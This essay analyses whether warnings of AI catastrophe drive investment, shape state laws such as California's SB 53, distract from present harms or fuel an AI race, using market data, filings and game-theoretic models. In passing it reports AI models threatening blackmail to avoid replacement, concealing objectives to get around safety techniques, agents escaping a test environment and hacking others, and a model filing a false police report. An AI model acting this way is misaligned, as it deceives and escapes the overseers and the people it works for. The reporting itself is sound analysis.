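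*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports two analysts' views on a possible slowdown in AI progress. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Fortune that if progress slowed, the big technology companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had. Their cash flow would rise, while chipmakers would lose sales. Dan Ives, another analyst, was more relaxed and wrote on X that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

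Roytburg lists other bad news from that Monday. Brent crude oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 percent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. These could easily have pushed the whole market down, but they don't explain why chipmakers fell so sharply while their customers rose. The proposed slowdown is probably the main reason for that split. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, since no laboratory had announced that it would stop training models. The fall might have been larger if investors had been sure it would happen.

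Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, evidently did not think the warnings were good for business. In July he had dismissed stories of an AI catastrophe as "science fiction", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that on the Tuesday after the fall, Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown at a conference in San Francisco, and Huang argued for moving as fast as possible. Few people have gained more from spending on AI than Huang. If fear of AI reliably increased that spending, he would have good reason to encourage that fear, or at least to keep quiet.

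Altman's decision is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch, since he put off selling shares when interest in the dangers of AI was highest. He may have had other reasons. Rising interest rates had made it a bad time to list a company, and at the end of the month the health technology firm Oura halted its own offering because of market uncertainty.

Share prices soon recovered from the fall. On 6 October the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93, about 2.6 percent above its level on 14 September, and the Nasdaq also set a record. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) attributes the gains to strong results from Foxconn, which supplies Nvidia, and a statement by AMD's chief executive that demand for computing still exceeded supply. Investors had returned to AI, or had never really left, because its suppliers could hardly keep up with their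 orders.

This evidence doesn't cover OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that critics most often accuse of selling fear, because neither had publicly traded shares in September. Coxon's warning could have made them look more valuable to private investors without affecting Nvidia's share price.

### Why did Anthropic warn its own investors?

Anthropic then sold shares to the public, which gives a more direct test. On 26 October it published its prospectus, the document a company must give to potential buyers of its shares. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that AI systems might take harmful actions on a large scale because of misalignment, badly specified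 goals or "self-preserving behaviors".

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes other passages in which the company admits that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Those models also do a growing share of its coding and safety research. The company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

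*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) includes an Axios chart showing that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing by Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012. Investors still bought the shares, which the company sold at $83 each and which began trading on 19 November, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. The Associated Press reported that the sale was the largest IPO on record, at about $81 billion.

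American law gives a simpler explanation for the warnings than that they helped to attract investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares. If the company leaves out an important fact that it should have included, investors who lose money can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares. Like the biotechnology firms that Tutton studied, Anthropic therefore had good reason to describe every danger its lawyers could identify.

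Anthropic's employees had made this risk especially hard to leave out of the prospectus. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, and Hubinger gave his own estimate in public seven weeks before the company published the prospectus. If Anthropic had not mentioned the risk, and an accident had later made the shares worthless, shareholders' lawyers would have shown those statements to a jury. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes a warning in the filing that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

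The State of AI had pointed out in September that talking about extinction used to have few drawbacks for Anthropic and helped it stand out as the safety-conscious company. This benefit differs from the one Serazio describes. A bank might choose Anthropic's models because the company seems careful, without believing that the models could end civilisation. Once the same statements had to appear in a legal document, they became a liability. Business journalists noticed this immediately. Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) offered the lawyers a list of joke risk factors.

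The section's length is also weak evidence of salesmanship. The second-longest example in the Axios chart, at 50,400 words, is the filing by Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people consider a danger to humanity. Most of Anthropic's risk factors concern matters other than extinction, including its lawsuits, its dispute with the Pentagon, and its commitments to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing whether or not customers want it.

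Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the risk of extinction very seriously, thinks the filing plays down the danger. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. But Mills calls the filing's risk factors the most extreme in the history of such filings. Both descriptions can be right, because the wording is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's own staff say in public.

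The filing opens with promises of faster science, much higher economic growth and cures for major diseases. Extinction appears among the legal warnings, next to advice that investing involves a high degree of risk. The company apparently thought that hope would attract more buyers than fear, and that the law required it to include the warnings.

Disclosure law better explains why Anthropic had to mention catastrophe than why it chose those exact words, since lawyers can usually find a softer phrase. The timing of the words could be checked, because Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June, three months before Coxon resigned, and the SEC normally releases such drafts after a company files publicly. If the June draft already contained the sentence about existential risk, Anthropic did not add it in response to the September warnings. A leaked draft contained a similar statement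 by 29 September, when Reuters reported that the company hoped for a valuation of up to $2 trillion. The S&P 500 fell 0.17 percent that day and the Nasdaq 0.09 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026), and part of that small loss was probably due to a report that consumer confidence was at its lowest since 2014.

Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. Within a week they had fallen below $83, and by 4 December they were about 45 percent above that price, according to Fortune. Anthropic's warnings about extinction stayed the same throughout, so they cannot explain these swings. The warnings might still have raised or lowered the price investors were willing to pay at the start, but a company growing very fast, with $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue, would have had plenty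 of buyers without them.

### Did ChatGPT cause both the money and the worry?

Before 2026, the usual evidence that warnings worked as a sales pitch was that warnings and investment had grown together. Funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives also signed open letters about AI's dangers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) accepted the correlation but found no evidence that the letters had caused the investment. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT had made people want to invest in AI, and that the faster development that followed had made others worry.

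The order of events supports them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. The first of the open letters came out in March, so it can't have persuaded Microsoft to make that investment.

One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published that first letter. The paper is a philosophical analysis, and its authors collected no data on investors. Their statement that there is no evidence of an effect means only that nobody had demonstrated one, and they prefer the ChatGPT explanation because it is simpler, not because they have tested it. That explanation also fits 2023 better than the years before. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with AI, so catastrophe claims may have contributed to the later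 investment indirectly, by influencing a few founders whose company went on to build a working chatbot that attracted investors.

Something similar may have happened in September 2026. When AI agents break out of a test and hack another company, people have reason to be frightened and also to think the agents are extremely capable. An investor who bought AI shares the following week could have been responding to the hack itself, not to what Coxon and Hubinger said about it.

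### How could someone find out?

Economists usually answer such questions with an event study, which measures how far a share moved beyond what the rest of the market would lead them to expect. They estimate the share's normal behaviour from several months of earlier prices, and then calculate its abnormal return on the day of the news:

abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

Here R is the share's actual return that day and M is the market's return. The number β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move.

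On 14 September, R for the chip index was −5.86 percent and M was −0.48 percent. If chip shares normally move 1.8 times as much as the market (β = 1.8) and α is zero, they should have fallen by about 0.9 percent, so their abnormal return was about −5.0 percent. If the abnormal return normally varies by about 1.5 points from day to day, a fall of 5 points is far too large to be ordinary noise. A real study would estimate α, β and the daily variation, which are assumed here.

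A rise in share prices on the day of a warning doesn't show that the warning attracted investment, because other events also affect prices. Nvidia's market value first passed $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. But Nvidia had published an unexpectedly high sales forecast six days earlier, and its shares had jumped 24 percent the day after the forecast.

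A good study would cover dozens of warnings and separate those that only describe a danger from those that also call for restraint. It would compare chipmakers, cloud companies and ordinary businesses, and leave out days with important financial news. For the years before Anthropic listed its shares, researchers could try prediction markets where traders bet on its value, though prices there are less reliable.

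Event studies are not much use for studying venture capital, because private investors take months to decide and rarely publish their reasons. An experiment would work better. Researchers could show professional investors descriptions of an AI company that are identical except for one randomly assigned paragraph. Some investors would read no forecast, others a hopeful claim that the technology will be enormously powerful, a warning that it could kill everyone, or that warning with a call to slow down. Each investor would then divide a fixed sum between the AI company and other investments, ideally with some real money at stake.

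The important comparison is between the hopeful claim and the plain warning. If both attract the same amount, warning of catastrophe draws no more investment than simply claiming that the technology is powerful. If investors' allocations typically differ by 20 percentage points, the researchers would need about 250 people in each group, or 1,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect. That is a lot of professional investors, but a large bank or a business school could probably recruit them.

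Swoboda and colleagues cited neither kind of study when they judged in 2025 that there was no evidence of an effect. Serazio and Seymour rely mainly on what a warning implies about AI's power. Documents could also provide evidence, as al-Zawahiri's memo did in the case of the anthrax warnings. An internal memo in which a fund manager gave the risk of extinction as a reason to invest in an AI company would be similar evidence that warnings work as a sales pitch, especially if the manager had written it before seeing the company's revenue.

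## Do warnings of catastrophe shape regulation, and whom does that help?

People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually want governments to do something about it, and since 2025 three American states have passed laws. Critics say that the warnings influence which dangers legislators think about, that they help big companies keep out small ones, or that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. The same writer often makes all three claims, but each needs its own evidence.

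### From extinction to fifty people

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its statement warning of extinction from AI. The following year, its lobbying arm helped to sponsor SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models. (In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it and often help to draft it.) Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice, which led to a much milder bill, SB 53, that he signed in September 2025.

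*SB 53* (2025), written by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gave members the case for the bill. It cited the extinction statement, forecasts by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei that human-level AI might be close, and several experiments. In one, researchers told a Claude model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The staff added that experts disagree about how dangerous such behaviour is.

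By the time the warnings became law they had shrunk a great deal. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That is roughly the scale of a bad train crash. The model must also do one of the following:

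- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Legislators might have written the first two items after reading about terrorism and hacking, but the third draws much more on decades of warnings that AI could escape human control.

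New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definition as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the three versions virtually identical. When the Illinois Senate Democrats announced their state's law, they said it would address catastrophic risks. Because the later laws borrowed from California's, the shared definition is weak evidence that legislators in the three states reached the same view independently.

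*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps to identify the visions of the future behind such policies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants an international "off switch". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 manifesto, treats technological growth as the source of everything good and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wants the communities that AI affects to help design it and to be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each camp treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes.

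Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which they interpret as equating size with danger. President Trump's 2025 order describes AI as a contest for global leadership, so regulation looks like a handicap. But Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and they can't find out by comparing texts. The computing threshold, which California also adopted, has a practical explanation too. A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training begins, but nobody can be sure what the finished model will be able to do.

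The sponsorship of SB 1047 is better evidence of influence than any resemblance between documents, because it shows that people who feared extinction helped choose the subject of legislation. They had much less control over the result. Yudkowsky's institute wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence, whereas California requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents, but lets them set the standards in it.

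### Who wanted the laws, and who fought them?

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen compared campaigners against AI risk to the Baptists of the Prohibition era, who wanted to ban alcohol on principle, and the bootleggers, who made money from the ban. He thought the bootleggers of AI were chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel, safe from start-ups and open-source software. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and was to blame for state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

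Andreessen had some reason to be suspicious. A month before his essay, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. A licence can keep out competitors because much of its cost is the same for companies of any size. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends half.

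None of the three states created a licence, and their laws largely spare start-ups. The full duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. California places fewer duties on developers that pass the computing threshold but earn less, and even they are not small, because training such a model is expensive. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, training takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour, though newer chips make it cheaper. New York exempts companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

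Lobbying also raised the thresholds, the opposite of what Sacks's accusation would lead one to expect, since a large company that wanted to burden smaller competitors would have preferred a low threshold. California's bill had set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million to satisfy opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York later adopted the same revenue threshold and made the same cut to its fine for a first violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

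Most of the organised industry fought these bills. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Amazon, Google and Meta are members of one of those three, the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the weakening of the state's RAISE Act to pressure from the technology industry. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, and legislators won back only part of what she had removed, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and by Greg Brockman of OpenAI announced that it would spend money to oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors.

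Illinois went further than the other two states. Its law is the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that there was fierce lobbying against it, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join, and that New York had dropped a similar requirement under heavy industry influence.

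Sacks's accusation fits Anthropic better than it fits the industry as a whole. The major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, according to the text of SB 53, so the law required little new of Anthropic and made less careful competitors catch up. Supporting a mild law may also have helped Anthropic avoid a stricter one. But those competitors were mostly other giants, not start-ups. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, makes nearly the opposite accusation, that big technology companies fight meaningful regulation and then call for help when their products become dangerous. The history of these three bills supports Public Citizen's view of most of the industry.

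SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who invented a danger to make a product sound impressive, or played down a real one, could therefore be breaking California law.

### Do warnings draw attention away from present harms?

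On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower AI development, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing known harms, whatever the executives believe. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, similarly called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. This argument, like Nordmann's complaint about the ethics of human enhancement, assumes that attention is scarce.

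Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

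Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes are within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third study asked for all three ratings.

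The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed. Hoes and Gilardi also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of these would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

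| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
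| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so the headlines may have made people slightly more worried about present harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just misses significance after the adjustment. The fall did not reappear in Study 3. That study was larger and asked each participant to rate every statement, though it included no Britons. Its result implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. The paper's title is still a little too confident, because the headlines could still distract people slightly from present harms.

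In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If the public has mostly ignored messages about extinction, those messages are unlikely to have distracted it from present harms for long.

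But the experiments measured the opinions of people who had just read a few headlines, and a person answering a survey can worry about one risk without worrying less about another. Legislators can hold only a limited number of hearings and foundations have limited budgets, and Hoes and Gilardi studied neither group. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes also claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

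The laws states have passed provide a rough check. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in the same year as SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The law firm Fisher Phillips calls the RAISE Act unusual because most state AI laws and bills deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. ZwillGen (2025) mentions others on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

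Legislators evidently addressed both present harms and catastrophic risk, but they might have passed more laws on present harms if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. A researcher could test this by counting the committee hearings and staff hours each state devoted to discrimination and consumer protection before and after it took up a bill on catastrophic risk. If the distraction argument is right, those counts should fall compared with states that had no such bill.

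### Using the companies' warnings against them

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on what the companies' leaders have said. It quotes Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also quotes the warning about insurance in Anthropic's prospectus, which the company had amended two days before the filing. The plaintiffs say of these warnings that the defendants "are not wrong".

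This is a literal case of criti-hype, but the plaintiffs are using it to ask a judge to stop the companies from developing their next products. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they also want to bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are developing AI that improves itself and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a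 public nuisance.

To sue under this law, a plaintiff must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association suing an insurer, so the groups may meet this requirement. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt the main work of some of the largest companies in the world.

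An executive's guess that the world will end is weak evidence that it will, but better evidence that the company knew about a danger and carried on. The plaintiffs can also cite recent incidents that would be worrying even if no executive had predicted catastrophe. These include OpenAI agents escaping from a test environment in July and an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

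Other lawsuits address both present and future harms, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to hurt themselves or others. The states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

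### Does any of this bring catastrophe closer?

Regulatory capture would change who owns advanced AI, but it would not necessarily make the AI more dangerous. If a few companies used safety rules to shut out competitors, they would gain a great deal of power over customers and governments, but they might also compete less fiercely with each other and take more time over safety. Anyone who fears dictatorship more than losing control of AI would reasonably think the extra safety was not worth the concentration of power.

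Distraction would mainly hurt people AI is already harming, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program. That injustice matters even if it has no connection with extinction. Ignoring small failures could also contribute to a later catastrophe if they had the same causes as large ones. A company that cannot stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm may also struggle to control a more capable system.

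The three state laws probably reduce the danger a little. They give AI companies no money and no reason to build faster, and they make it harder to hide a serious accident. Their main risk is false reassurance, since a company can publish a poor plan, follow it and still comply with the law. Illinois's auditors will check whether companies follow their plans, which is useful only if the plans are good.

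A political backlash could do more harm if alarming forecasts lead opponents to block safety rules that would otherwise have passed quietly. Sacks used Anthropic's warnings to argue against state regulation, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, months before any of the three states acted, so he needed little provocation to oppose regulation. His administration's main stated reason for avoiding broad regulation is that such rules could help China overtake the United States.

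## Does talk of an AI race create the race?

American officials who fear that China will overtake the United States have a reason to speed up AI and not to regulate it. Chinese officials who see the Americans hurrying may then hurry too. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that complained of fearmongering and was republished by the AI Now Institute, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages such competition between nations.

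The process starts with the claim that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI will gain an advantage no rival can reverse. Officials in each country expect the other side to believe this and to rush. Coming second looks disastrous, so each government speeds up its own work or helps its companies move faster. Safety testing takes time, which makes it tempting to cut. All this can happen even if the claim is false, and each side's haste gives the other new evidence that the race is real. As in the toy example with two self-consistent forecasts, a forecast of either restraint or a rush could prove correct if everyone believed it.

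Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. Talk alone can make it harder to discuss risks openly, because people who want to win start to see caution as an obstacle. An actual race also rewards companies and governments for cutting corners on safety, and it makes conflict more likely. Even if nothing goes wrong, the winner may gain too much power. They thought the talk had some basis, since laboratories were already competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. But they wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encouraged countries to work together.

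Ó hÉigeartaigh restated the argument more bluntly in his 2025 essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing to build superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

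China's published policies give this view some support. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI and concentrates on using AI in ordinary industries. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China says only that it will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which it would probably have to do to build AGI quickly. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government racing in secret would also leave AGI out of its published plans, although a huge pool of chips would be hard to hide.

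### How a race lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

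score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions do not affect these probabilities.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

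In an example with two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, neither team at first knows anyone's capability, including its own. They choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. Winning is worth s and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains sε/2. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which is a loss of ε/2. Since s can't exceed 1, the gain is never larger than the loss. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the probability of disaster is zero.

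If each team learns its own capability, a weak team knows that it will probably lose, so it gives up little by taking risks. In equilibrium each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team still wins, but it has taken some risk in case its rival is close behind. On average the probability of disaster is one third.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team can work out exactly how careful it can be and still win. If its lead is Δ, the weaker team can overtake it only by setting its own safety level more than Δ below the leader's. When the leader chooses a safety level of Δ, the weaker team would have to go below zero, which is impossible. The leader therefore chooses Δ, or complete safety if its lead is 1 or more. A close contest is extremely dangerous because the leader's safety level is then near zero. The average probability of disaster is 5/12, or about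 42 percent.

In this case, better knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster from zero to 42 percent, because a weak team learns that it needs to take risks and a team with a narrow lead learns that it could lose by being careful. The table gives the probability of disaster for the same two teams at two levels of enmity.

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
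| Its own capability | 19% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 23% | 42% |

Race rhetoric can easily increase enmity. If a politician persuades the public that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction, the public's enmity, e, is 1. In this example, raising e from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the risk whenever the teams know anything about their capabilities.

The model doesn't include false reports, but they are easy to add. Suppose the leader is really ahead by 1 and could be completely safe and still win. If an alarmist convinces it that its lead is only 0.2, it will cut its safety to 0.2 and accept an 80 percent chance of disaster to stay ahead.

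Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI decides everything, so their model can't test that claim. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think spies would soon copy the winner's work. If they are right, second place is worth more and teams have less reason to take risks. The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage, but a company whose AI agents break into other people's computers may lose customers.

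### Two forecasts that reached Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards, and thought the American government would end up running the effort to build them. He wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He also feared losing control of AI, and used this as an argument for racing, because if the United States had a large lead, it could use part of that time to make superintelligence safe.

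In the model, a leader that is far enough ahead takes no risks, which partly supports him. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would neither attack before the United States finished nor refuse its terms afterwards. They also doubt that an American government with a long lead would use that lead for safety, and warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

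Aschenbrenner's essay had politically connected readers. Ivanka Trump recommended it to her followers in September 2024, though she had no government post. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had described a very similar project five months earlier, but there is no public evidence that the commissioners got the idea from him. Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research, not to build AGI.

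In October 2022, before the essay appeared, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This was the most important American policy aimed at slowing China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it partly to a fear of what China might do if it reached AGI first. Transformer names several officials behind the controls, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also published the model of Armstrong and colleagues. After ChatGPT appeared, senior officials became more worried about AGI and about whoever reached it first gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase Bostrom had popularised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

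This is probably the best evidence that people who feared an AI catastrophe helped shape the rivalry. But the controls were meant to slow China down, and whether they made the world more dangerous depends on how China responds. China might develop AI later, or it might build its own chips and become less willing to negotiate.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four colleagues as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company and its Chinese rival. Chinese spies steal one of the company's models, and the company later finds signs that a more advanced model is misaligned. In one ending, the company carries on because China is only about two months behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down long enough to build a safer system. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security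 Scatology* calls the story "speculative science fiction".

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He gave this answer even though he had read a story in which racing kills everyone. But *AI 2027* probably didn't give him his concern about the race, since he had told a summit in Paris two months before it appeared that worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

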